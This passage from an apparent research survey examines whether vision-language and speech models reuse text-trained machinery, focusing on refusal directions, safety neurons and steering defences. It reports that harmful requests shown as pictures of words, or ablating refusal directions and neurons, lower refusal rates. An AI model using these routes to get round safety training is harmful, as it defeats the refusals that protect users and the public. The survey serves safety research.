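But recovery doesn't always mean that the old mechanism returns. Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model that kept its symbolic strategy even after a final stage of training on text alone, and they suggest that some mechanisms may be hard to unlearn. They didn't check whether the positional circuit was still there. To find out, one could block attention from each shape to its colour and give the model a short list. If the model still found the right item by position, image training would have added a strategy without erasing the old one.

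## Does refusal learned on text respond to harmful images?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from written examples. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data usually used to add vision contains few harmful examples, so a VLM inherits most of its refusals from its base model. If those refusals also work for harmful pictures, image training probably didn't build the circuitry that produces them.

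### Refusal as a direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average the residual stream at the last token for each group, and subtract:

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 requests of each kind. For a new request with activation $h$, the projection $h \cdot \hat r$ measures how far the activation points towards refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing this one refusal direction in text models also suppresses refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) builds on that work.

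Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The paper also describes a prompting task in which the two directions have opposite effects. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites other studies that found several independent safety directions, and one that found steering vectors generalise unreliably.

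If image tokens reach the same features as text, a harmful request shown as a picture should move the residual stream along $\hat r$ about as far as the written request does. There are three ways this could fail:

- The model doesn't recognise the harm. A probe would then find little difference between harmful and harmless pictures.
- The model recognises the harm but doesn't connect it to refusal. A probe would find the difference, but the model would answer anyway.
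- Image training has weakened refusal itself. The model would then refuse fewer written requests too.

### Image training leaves refusal of text mostly intact

Xu and colleagues tested the third possibility on 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. They had one VLM caption each image, then asked three others to describe the harmful content, once from the image and once from the caption. They also gave the captions to the base models. The table shows how often the models avoided a harmful response, averaged over the seven categories.

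| VLM | Base model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (base: Mistral) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP (base: Vicuna) | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (base: Qwen) | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

InstructBLIP is the most useful case because its language model stays frozen. Image training can't have weakened its refusal of text, yet it almost never refuses the images. Its scores on captions still differ from its base model's by up to 2.5 points in a single category, which gives a rough measure of noise. The largest losses in the other two VLMs are similar, at 2.9 and 2.5 points.

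The test is crude. A model has little reason to refuse to describe a glass of beer, and a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, judged the responses. But the test used the same instruction and judge for captions and images, so these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Zong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that VLMs become less safe because they forget their safety training while learning to process images. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite two later studies that found very little loss of safety in the tuned language models. Image training therefore seems to weaken refusal less than it weakens the ability to follow formatting rules.

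### The same request as text, picture and caption

Zou and colleagues tested five VLMs on MM-SafetyBench, which presents requests from 13 prohibited areas in several forms. The table shows the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase. The last column shows results with ECSO, a defence that converts the image into a caption so the language model can respond to text.

| VLM | Written request | Generated picture | Picture of the words | Picture of the words, with captioning defence |
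|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 69.3% | 43.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 35.2% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 69.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 49.0% |

Pictures of words raise the rate by 19 to 25 points, and captioning the pictures brings it back down to the level for text, or below it. The language model can therefore still refuse the content when it receives it as text.

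Generated pictures make little difference to the rate of unsafe answers on average, but they raise it sharply for some topics and lower it sharply for others. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rises from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity and falls from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. Confused answers count as unsafe if they contain no refusal phrase, so these figures overstate how often the models give real help.

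### Can a probe find the harm?

To test whether VLMs recognise harm in pictures, Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activation at the last token. The probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers when a caption replaced the image, but reached only about 65% with the image itself.

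A probe trained on captions and tested on images did slightly worse, at about 60%. It classified about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that adding an image shifts the activation towards the "safe" side. Even a blank image has some of this effect.

A shift can't be the whole problem, though. We can roughly separate two effects by writing the projection of an image request onto the refusal direction as

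$$h \cdot \hat r \approx o + g\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, $o$ is the offset that comes with any image, and $g$ is the strength of the harm signal. A probe trained on images can learn the offset and move its threshold to match. Since that probe still reaches only 65%, the harm signal must be weak or inconsistent as well.

The images contain enough information to recognise the harm, since a VLM wrote the captions from them and the probes could classify those captions well. However, the VLM was instructed to describe the image in light of the request, which may have led it to mention harmful details that a model wouldn't normally extract before answering.

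Zou and colleagues then tried to correct the shift. Their method, ShiftDC, has the VLM caption the image and compares the activation with the image, $x_{\text{img}}$, to the activation with the caption, $x_{\text{cap}}$. It removes the part of the difference that lies along the safety direction $s$:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

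This correction lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on pictures of words from 69.3% to 39.7%. But it also gives the activation exactly the caption's safety score, since $\hat x \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s$. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can act on a harm signal from text while processing a picture, but not that the picture's own signal would have been strong enough without the shift.

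### Do images look safer or more harmful?

D'Incà and colleagues found what looks like the opposite shift in Gemma 3, and to a lesser extent in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Activations for images point towards refusal whether or not the images are safe.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Zou and colleagues measured how an activation changes when an image replaces its caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the angle between the whole activation and the refusal direction. A component that all activations share could make that angle small even if images lie further from refusal than captions do. The studies also used different models and prompts. Both results suggest that the presence of an image can affect the projection onto the refusal direction more than what the image shows.

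To remove this effect, D'Incà and colleagues average the activations for randomly coloured images, $\mu$, and subtract the average from every image's activation. Harmful and harmless images then separate more clearly by cosine similarity. But subtracting the same vector from both can't change the difference between their projections:

$$(h_{\text{harmful}}-\mu)\cdot\hat r - (h_{\text{safe}}-\mu)\cdot\hat r = (h_{\text{harmful}}-h_{\text{safe}})\cdot\hat r$$

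Removing the shared component shortens the activations, which widens the cosine gap. The harm signal must therefore have been there from the start, hidden by a large offset.

Their steering experiment is better evidence that text and images share a refusal direction. They extracted a direction at each layer using text alone, then amplified whatever component an image's activation already had along it:

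$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Steering made the models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. The method only scales a component already present, so harmful images probably had more of it, although they may also have been closer to a refusal to begin with. Steering was indiscriminate at some layers. At layer 10, it made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of safe images.

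The full defence subtracts the offset first, steers only activations that point towards refusal, and chooses the layer and strength without any harmful images. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate by 59.4 points on a benchmark of harmful video requests, so a text-derived direction can be useful for video too. However, this direction comes from the language model inside the finished VLM and may differ from the base model's.

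### Recognised but not refused

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. Half were answers to prompts from VLSBench, a benchmark where the harmful intent is clear only from the image. The other half were answers to prompts from SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless alone but unsafe together.

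In 37% of the failures, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the image. One picture showed a woman holding a gun, and the model answered a question about communicating under pressure without mentioning the gun. In the other 63%, the answer addressed the dangerous part but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. When asked about replacing parts of a "mechanical item", the model identified the item as a firearm and then gave advice.

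These percentages describe the model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. The model may have represented the gun without mentioning it. Still, the larger group shows that recognising an object isn't enough to trigger refusal.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for the layers where adding a refusal direction has a particularly large effect. These are mainly layers 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 20 to 48 in Gemma-3-12B. When the model refused a harmful written request, the harmful words received 16.2% of its attention to text tokens in these layers. When it failed to refuse a harmful picture, the harmful patches received only 3.0% of its attention to image tokens.

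The gap is hard to interpret because an image has many more tokens than a short text request, so each token would receive a smaller share of attention even if attention were spread evenly. The comparison also sets text requests that the model refused against images that it failed to refuse. Images that it did refuse would make a better comparison.

In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the failed image requests from the average for refused text requests, then added the difference to the activations for image requests. This made the models more likely to refuse. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma-3, just before the refusal layers, adding the difference had a much smaller effect on harmless image questions.

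They suggest that this direction makes the model more alert to danger without simply forcing it to refuse. But the vector's definition partly builds in that result:

$$\mu_{\text{image}} + (\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}) = \mu_{\text{text}}$$

It moves the average risky image request exactly to the average refused text request, but it is not guaranteed to move harmless questions there. The experiment shows that the later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right signal.

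Xu and colleagues had found something similar in older VLMs. They used the logit lens to find the layers where words such as "sorry" begin to gain the most probability. Adding the caption's average activation to every image token increased refusal, especially when it was added in those layers. Their prompt told the model to apologise if the input was harmful, so they may partly have found the layers the model uses to follow that instruction.

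### Do text and images use the same safety neurons?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in ten newer VLMs. They presented 472 harmful intents as written requests, as pictures of the harmful activity, and as pictures of the words. They paired the pictures with a neutral question about the steps of the activity shown.

The researchers also searched each model for text safety neurons, which cause it to refuse written requests. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. They repeated the search after ablating the first neurons they found, because other neurons can compensate for missing ones. The last two columns show how many percentage points the refusal rate changed when all the text safety neurons were ablated. For harmful written requests, the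 change is an average over eight conditions, one without an image and seven with different kinds of image, so the refusal rate before ablation differs from the rate in the first column. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refused 85.6% of the requests without an image but 93.0% on average over the eight conditions.

| VLM | Written request refused | Picture of the words refused | Harmful picture refused | Change for harmful written requests | Change for harmful pictures |
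|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% | −72.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | −87.0 | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% | −11.1 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | −27.0 | −25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | −8.0 | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | −40.0 | −9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% | −43.1 | −13.6 |
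| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% | −48.9 | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | −26.7 | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% | −65.0 | +0.2 |

These models refuse harmful pictures far more often than the three VLMs Xu and colleagues tested, although the tasks differ. Most also refuse pictures of words nearly as often as written requests. The gap between text and pictures may be somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose intents that models consistently refuse as text.

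The last column is the best evidence here for a shared mechanism. Ablating 48 to 130 neurons chosen only for their effect on written requests makes nine of the ten models refuse fewer harmful pictures. Across all ten, the refusal rate for pictures drops by about 20 points on average. GLM-4.1V refuses so few pictures even before ablation that its rate could not fall much. In four models, refusals drop about as much for pictures as for text, or more.

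Ablation may sometimes remove only the usual wording of a refusal. Li and colleagues found that in some models it mainly removed standard refusal phrases, and a judge still counted many answers as refusals. The table uses the judge's verdicts, which reduces this problem.

The same kind of search using pictures found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, and ablating them had little consistent effect on new pictures. The paper concludes that text safety is concentrated in a few places, while visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions.

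The evidence that image refusal involves 50 directions is weak, at least in Qwen2.5-VL. Removing the top direction for images lowers refusal by 30 points, and removing the top 50 lowers it by 53. But removing one random direction lowers it by 5 points, and removing 50 random directions lowers it by 25. Subtracting these baseline drops leaves 25 points for one direction and 28 for 50, so the first direction accounts for almost all of the effect. For text, removing five directions lowers refusal by only 5 points, so this test barely captures text refusal.

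The neuron results make reuse plausible, but the search began with the finished VLMs, so image training or later safety training could have changed these neurons or connected them to images. To test this for Qwen3-VL-8B, researchers could ablate the same 92 neurons in its base model, Qwen3-8B, and see whether it refuses fewer written requests. They could then restore the base weights of those neurons in the VLM and see whether it still refuses harmful pictures. If both models depended on the neurons and the restored VLM still refused, reuse would be the best explanation.

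### Features that promote unsafe answers

Batra and colleagues also used MMDiff, their method for comparing a VLM's features with its base model's, to study safety in PaliGemma 2. They looked for features that were more active on VLSBench than on ordinary image questions, then removed them one at a time. They used another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge whether each answer engaged with the unsafe request. The table shows the top feature in each category, with changes in percentage points.

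| Category | Unsafe answers on VLSBench | Accuracy on general yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | −28.1 | +0.9 |
| Erotic content | −26.6 | −0.7 |
| Privacy | −26.0 | −0.1 |
| Violence | −24.4 | −0.1 |
| Hate | −21.1 | −0.8 |
| Illegal activity | −18.0 | +0.7 |

The average drop over all 1,061 candidate features was 9.67 points, and general accuracy hardly changed. The rate of unsafe answers to 100 harmless requests rose by less than half a point on average.

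Removing one of these features makes unsafe answers less common, whereas removing a refusal direction makes a model refuse less. A feature could promote unsafe answers by helping the model identify the dangerous object or explain how to use it. The results therefore don't show whether harmful pictures activate the refusal mechanism the model learned from text.

A lower rate of unsafe answers may not mean that the model is refusing. Batra and colleagues report that removing some of the candidates makes generation collapse, and that they need a separate filter to exclude those cases. Garbled text doesn't help with a harmful request, so it can count as a safety improvement. The controls could also miss the collapse, because a model that can no longer write a paragraph might still answer "yes" or "no" correctly, and a garbled answer to a harmless request wouldn't be unsafe.

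### How much safety training needs images?

Ordinary safety training on text hardly carried over to images in the older VLMs. Xu and colleagues also tested training a VLM on text alone to unlearn harmful answers. The resulting model, built on Mistral, avoided a harmful response to 13.5% of their images on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6. Text-only training can therefore carry over to images, but the model still responded harmfully to most of them.

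Their own method, TGA, makes the activations for an image more like those for its caption at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L} \ni -\sum_j \cos\left(\bar I_j,\, \bar C_j\right)$$

where $\bar I_j$ and $\bar C_j$ are the average activations for the image and the caption at layer $j$. This raised the average to 21.2% without training the model to refuse harmful images. Mistral itself scored 33.8% on the captions, so better alignment with text recovers a good part of its refusal ability.

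However, TGA also retrieves a related text for each image from a collection that includes 5,000 harmful texts, so some of its refusals may be responses to that text. Even without retrieved text, the model did better than LLaVA-1.5, so the aligned activations probably explain at least part of the improvement.

A small amount of safety data with images can have a much larger effect. Zong and colleagues reported in 2024 that an inexpensive set of safety examples could restore refusal in vision-language models. More recently, Lee and colleagues trained two models on 1,400 examples, made by pairing each of 700 photographs with one harmless question and one that was harmful only in combination with the picture. They compared the results with Pragma-VL, which uses about 123,000 annotated items to train a reward model and 20,000 of them for reinforcement learning.

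| VLM | Safety training | Safe answers on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The smaller dataset targets the kind of harm SIUO measures, while Pragma-VL's covers safety more broadly, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Lee and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't show how robust the new behaviour is.

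Still, 700 examples of refusal are unlikely to teach a model to recognise dangerous objects and situations from scratch. The training more likely retunes the model, connecting things it already recognises with a refusal it can already produce. One could test this by repeating the training with the language model frozen and only the connector trained. If the model became just as safe, its language weights would already have contained what it needed to refuse these pictures.

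## Do speech and audio encoders give the same answer?

Language models can also take sound through an attached encoder. Speech is in one way easier to study than pictures, because researchers can give a model the same words as sound and as text, whereas a caption always leaves out some of the picture. The words also come in the same order in both forms, so each stretch of a recording lines up with a word in the transcript.

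A transcript leaves out tone of voice, the speaker's identity and sounds such as barking. If a speech model mostly reuses its machinery for text, it should handle what people say better than how they say it.

### From recording to speech tokens

The closest speech counterpart to LiMBeR is SLAM-ASR, which Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*. SLAM-ASR does automatic speech recognition (ASR), which means turning speech into text. It trains only a small connector between a frozen speech encoder and a frozen language model.

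Suppose a recording lasts ten seconds. The encoder, HuBERT X-Large, produces 50 vectors (frames) a second, or 500 in all. To shorten the sequence, SLAM-ASR joins every five frames end to end:

$$z_i = h_{5i} \oplus h_{5i+1} \oplus \dots \oplus h_{5i+4}$$

This leaves 100 longer vectors. The connector, a two-layer network with 21.5 million weights, maps each one into the input space of Vicuna-7B:

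$$E_i = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z_i)$$

Each $E_i$ is a speech token covering a tenth of a second, so most words take several tokens. Vicuna receives the tokens with an instruction to transcribe the speech, then writes out the words.

The connector processes each tenth of a second separately, so it can't put together a long word. Either the encoder, which can use the rest of the recording, or the language model has to do that.

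### Transcription with frozen language weights

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

which can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, SLAM-ASR makes 1.94% errors on the easier test set and 3.81% on the harder one. Conformer, a dedicated speech recogniser trained on the same 960 hours, makes 2.1% and 4.3%. Frozen language weights therefore suffice for excellent transcription of audiobooks.

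However, HuBERT had already been trained on LibriSpeech transcripts before Ma and colleagues froze it, so it may have left little for Vicuna to do. Their comparison of encoders, in which Vicuna stays frozen with every encoder, is more informative.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Errors, easier set | Errors, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic acoustic features) | – | 68.95% | 99.37% |
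| HuBERT X-Large | Speech without transcripts | 4.29% | 6.66% |
| HuBERT X-Large, fine-tuned | The same, then LibriSpeech transcripts | 1.94% | 3.81% |
| WavLM Large | Speech without transcripts | 2.37% | 4.90% |
| Whisper-large | Speech with transcripts and translations | 2.58% | 6.47% |

WavLM and BEIT both learned without text, but WavLM does better here than Whisper, while BEIT did much worse than CLIP in LiMBeR. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Spelling largely follows sound, so an encoder that separates the sounds of speech provides most of the information needed for a transcript. An image encoder that separates textures may still confuse similar animals, such as squirrels and rabbits.

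Ma and colleagues also saw the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of the transcript jump during training. In one run with a smaller language model, accuracy quickly reached about 40%, then jumped after about 1,000 steps. They call this "capability emergence", but the encoder and language model were frozen, so only the connector can have changed. The language model may have reached the early 40% mostly without using the audio, since during training it is given the correct preceding words and can often predict the next one from those alone.

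### What tuning the language model adds

Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR*, tested the system on less familiar recordings. They used WavLM as the encoder and compared SLAM-ASR with a dedicated recogniser, WavLM with one added output layer. For some tests, they also trained a version of SLAM-ASR with LoRA added to the language model. The figures are word error rates.

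| Training data | Test data | Dedicated recogniser | SLAM-ASR, language model frozen | SLAM-ASR with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Audiobooks | 2.6% | 2.6% | – |
| Audiobooks | Contact-centre calls | 31.8% | 69.7% | – |
| Contact-centre calls | Contact-centre calls | 17.0% | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| Contact-centre calls | Audiobooks | 17.1% | 60.4% | 22.5% |

The frozen version does well on the kind of recording it trained on and badly on others. Even slowing the audiobooks to half speed raised its error rate to nearly 12%. The words were the same, but each one took twice as many speech tokens.

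Tuning the language model helps a little on familiar recordings and a great deal on unfamiliar ones. The language model may have gained a computation it lacked, such as merging a long sequence of tokens into one word, or the connector may have found a more general mapping because the language model could adapt to it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the LoRA runs also used higher numerical precision, without which training failed to converge.

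*The Eloquence team submission for task 1 of MLC-SLM challenge* (2025) reports that training the connector and language model together generally worked better than training them in separate stages. That fits the idea that the two adapt to each other, but it doesn't show what changed inside the language model.

### What do speech tokens resemble at the input?

Kumar and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each speech token in a recording of someone reading out a phone number. The nearest entries included "uto", "typeof" and "Jahr" when the language model was frozen, and "that", "Three", "one" and a long run of "Five" when it was trained with LoRA.

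The frozen system still transcribes these recordings with a 13.8% error rate, so its tokens are useful even though this test finds no words in them. As with LiMBeR's image tokens, the gibberish doesn't rule out that the tokens resemble words in context.

Oddly, changing the language model makes the *connector's* output more readable. One possible reason is that a frozen chat model given "Five Five Five Five" would tend to repeat all four words, while a tuned model can learn to merge them. The connector could then produce plain words. This is speculation about a single printed example, but giving both language models written lists with repeated words would test it.

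Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the same lookup in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*. For 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages, they found the vocabulary entries nearest to the output of three models' connectors. They then checked whether any of the entries for each spoken word matched the word itself, then a translation, then a word of similar meaning, then a string with at least half of the same sounds.

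In one example, a French speaker says "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), and the nearest entries include "him", "die" and "Sunday". SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper encoders, often produce English words with the right meaning, even for languages outside their own speech training. Phi-4-Multimodal more often produces pieces that *sound* like the original, such as "PO'", "ce" and "base" for the French "possible".

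The researchers suggest the difference comes from the encoders. Whisper learned to translate speech into English as well as transcribe it, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe. If so, the translation happens before the language model receives any input, so it is not evidence for or against new circuitry in the language model.

None of these tests matched more than about half of the words. Some of those matches may be due to chance, especially in Qwen2-Audio, where a token covers 40 milliseconds, compared with 340 in SALMONN, so each word has more chances to match. Comparing each word with the tokens of an unrelated word would show how many matches to expect by chance.

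### Words in the middle layers

Some speech models represent speech as a sequence of discrete units instead of using a connector. Researchers add these units to the language model's vocabulary and train the whole model to predict what comes next. In interleaved training, the sequence switches between speech and text mid-sentence. For example, a model might receive "the monkey climbed" as text and the next few words as speech units, then have to predict "tree" as text.

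*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applies the logit lens to models of this type. In one built on Llama-3.2-3B, the lens decodes speech positions mostly as speech units in about the first two layers, as text from there to about layer 25, and as speech units again at the end. When the model is given a spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, its middle layers contain the words of the prompt and "London", a word that has not been spoken.

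A spoken word counted as recovered if it was among the ten most likely tokens at any of its positions in any layer. On 282 short synthetic prompts, the logit lens recovered 62% of words, a version of LatentLens recovered 68% and linear probes recovered 88%. This measure gives each word many chances to be counted, but control words of similar frequency were recovered much less often. On natural speech, the logit lens recovered 72% of words.

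The next word can be recovered less often, 24% of the time with the logit lens on the synthetic prompts. Recovering it at all is expected, because interleaved training directly rewards predicting the next word as text. The first result is more interesting because the training never rewards producing the text of the word currently being spoken.

Sternberg and colleagues then trained versions of the model that differed in their starting weights and data:

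| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text-trained Llama | Speech | 0.2% |
| Text-trained Llama | Speech and text, kept separate | 3.8% |
| Text-trained Llama | One-third interleaved | 48.8% |
| Text-trained Llama | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text-trained Llama | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Random | Speech and text, kept separate | 5.8% |
| Random | One-third interleaved | 2.2% |

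The same interleaved data produced hidden transcripts when the model started from a text-trained network and almost none when it started from random weights. Research on images mostly lacks this comparison. The transcripts therefore seem to depend on something the model had learned from text. However, the models that started from random weights saw far less text, so longer training might have produced transcripts in them too. The five-sixths result also shows that text training plus interleaving isn't always enough to produce transcripts.

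The early layers must still have learned to turn strings of speech units into words, because Llama had not previously been trained on these units. The readings suggest that this happens gradually, with "kingdom" first appearing as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack". A text model already assembles word pieces into words in a similar way, so training may have retuned that mechanism or built a new one. Restoring Llama's original weights in the early attention heads, while keeping the new input vectors, would help show which happened.

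The last layers return to speech because these models also produce it. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a speech generator built on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Layers 0 to 14 contain many SAE features that respond to both audio and text, while at layer 16 of 24, 76% of the features respond mainly to audio.

None of this shows that a model *uses* its hidden transcript. Models with more recoverable words scored higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70), but better training could improve both. Sternberg and colleagues say their study includes no causal test.

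### Does a speech model work like a transcriber plus a text model?

A traditional voice assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a separate language model answers the transcript. A cascade reuses the text model by design. If a speech model behaves like a cascade on every example, it may well work the same way internally.

Billa (2026) tested this in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. For a recording $A$, its transcript $T$ and the right answer $Y$, he defines the information that only the sound provides as

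$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. When $\Delta I_Y$ is close to zero, as for a question about general knowledge, a speech model and a cascade with the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

Earlier comparisons often used a different language model in the cascade. Billa instead built each cascade from Whisper and the model he identified as the speech model's base. He measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ultravox, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.93 against its cascade on sorting news by topic, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a review is positive. Two cascades with the same language model but different versions of Whisper scored 0.93 to 0.98 against each other. Taking that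 range as the practical upper limit, Ultravox reached it only on sorting news.

The errors are more informative. When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake must have come from how Llama classifies news. This is good evidence that Ultravox's answers depend on the same machinery that processes text, at least for news classification.

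Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on reviews. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently. But he paired it with Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, and his measurements of Qwen2-Audio go up to layer 31, so the two language models can't be the same. The low agreement may therefore come from comparing different text models, which is the problem his method was meant to remove.

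The similarity also weakens in background noise. When chatter was as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on the three text tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them.

### Is the hidden transcript necessary?

Billa looked inside Ultravox for the transcript too. At layer 16, only 1% of the tokens that the logit lens decoded at audio positions matched the transcript, but at layer 31, 34% did. He gave the decoded text from layer 31 to a second copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly ($\kappa = 0.94$). On reviews, it scored 51.3%, no better than guessing, while Ultravox scored 84.2%.

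A few keywords can identify a news topic, but a single "not" can reverse the sentiment of a review. Ultravox must therefore have access to information that this decoded text lacks. The decoded words also form at audio positions near layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, which leaves almost no attention layers to carry them to the answer. The text that the logit lens finds there is probably a by-product, and the useful form of the words must exist earlier. Sternberg and colleagues found words in the middle layers, but in differently trained models.

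Billa used LEACE to test whether text information is necessary. This method removes the directions a linear probe could use to detect a chosen kind of information. Billa applied it at nine layers of Ultravox at once. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | No change | Directions for words removed | Directions for character sequences removed | Directions for pitch and loudness removed | Random directions removed |
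|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 82.9 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 70.0 | 78.9 |
| Positive or negative review | 86.1 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 84.6 |
| Commonsense | 70.4 | 0.1 | 44.9 | 50.8 | 58.6 |
| Emotion | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 37.7 | 18.9 |
| Sarcasm | 57.2 | 0.3 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

Guessing alone gets about 50% on reviews, so the zeros, like Cui and colleagues' zero scores, look too low to prove Billa's claim that the model needs its text representation. The erasure also ran while the model was writing its answer, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to write any answer.

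A better test would erase these directions only at the audio positions, not in the answer. The same erasure on a written version of each question would be a control. If that also reduced accuracy to zero, the experiment would show nothing specific to speech.

### Tone, speakers and animal sounds

Emotion is a harder case for reuse, because the information may be entirely in the voice. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, tested how well three audio models identify four properties of a recording, with 500 recordings for each. They used the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to measure how often the right label beat the other labels at layer $\ell$, a score they call $I^\ell$. They then averaged the layers, weighting each by how far it exceeded a threshold slightly above chance:

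$$\ell^* = \frac{\sum_\ell s^\ell\,\ell}{\sum_\ell s^\ell}, \qquad s^\ell = \max\left(0,\; I^\ell - \frac{1.2}{\text{number of labels}}\right)$$

| Property | Labels | DeSTA2 accuracy | Qwen-Audio accuracy | Qwen2-Audio accuracy | Average layer in Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 86.2% | 24.4 |
| Spoken language | 8 | 91.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 28.6 |
| Emotion | 5 | 33.5% | 43.2% | 64.4% | 29.9 |
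| Animal | 9 | 18.7% | 68.2% | 88.8% | 28.2 |

Animal sounds have no transcript, but Qwen2-Audio handles them about as well as it identifies languages. Naming a dog from its bark is much like naming it from a photograph, because the encoder has to distinguish the sounds and the language model already has the word "dog". So a lack of words in the input doesn't by itself prevent the model from reusing existing circuitry.

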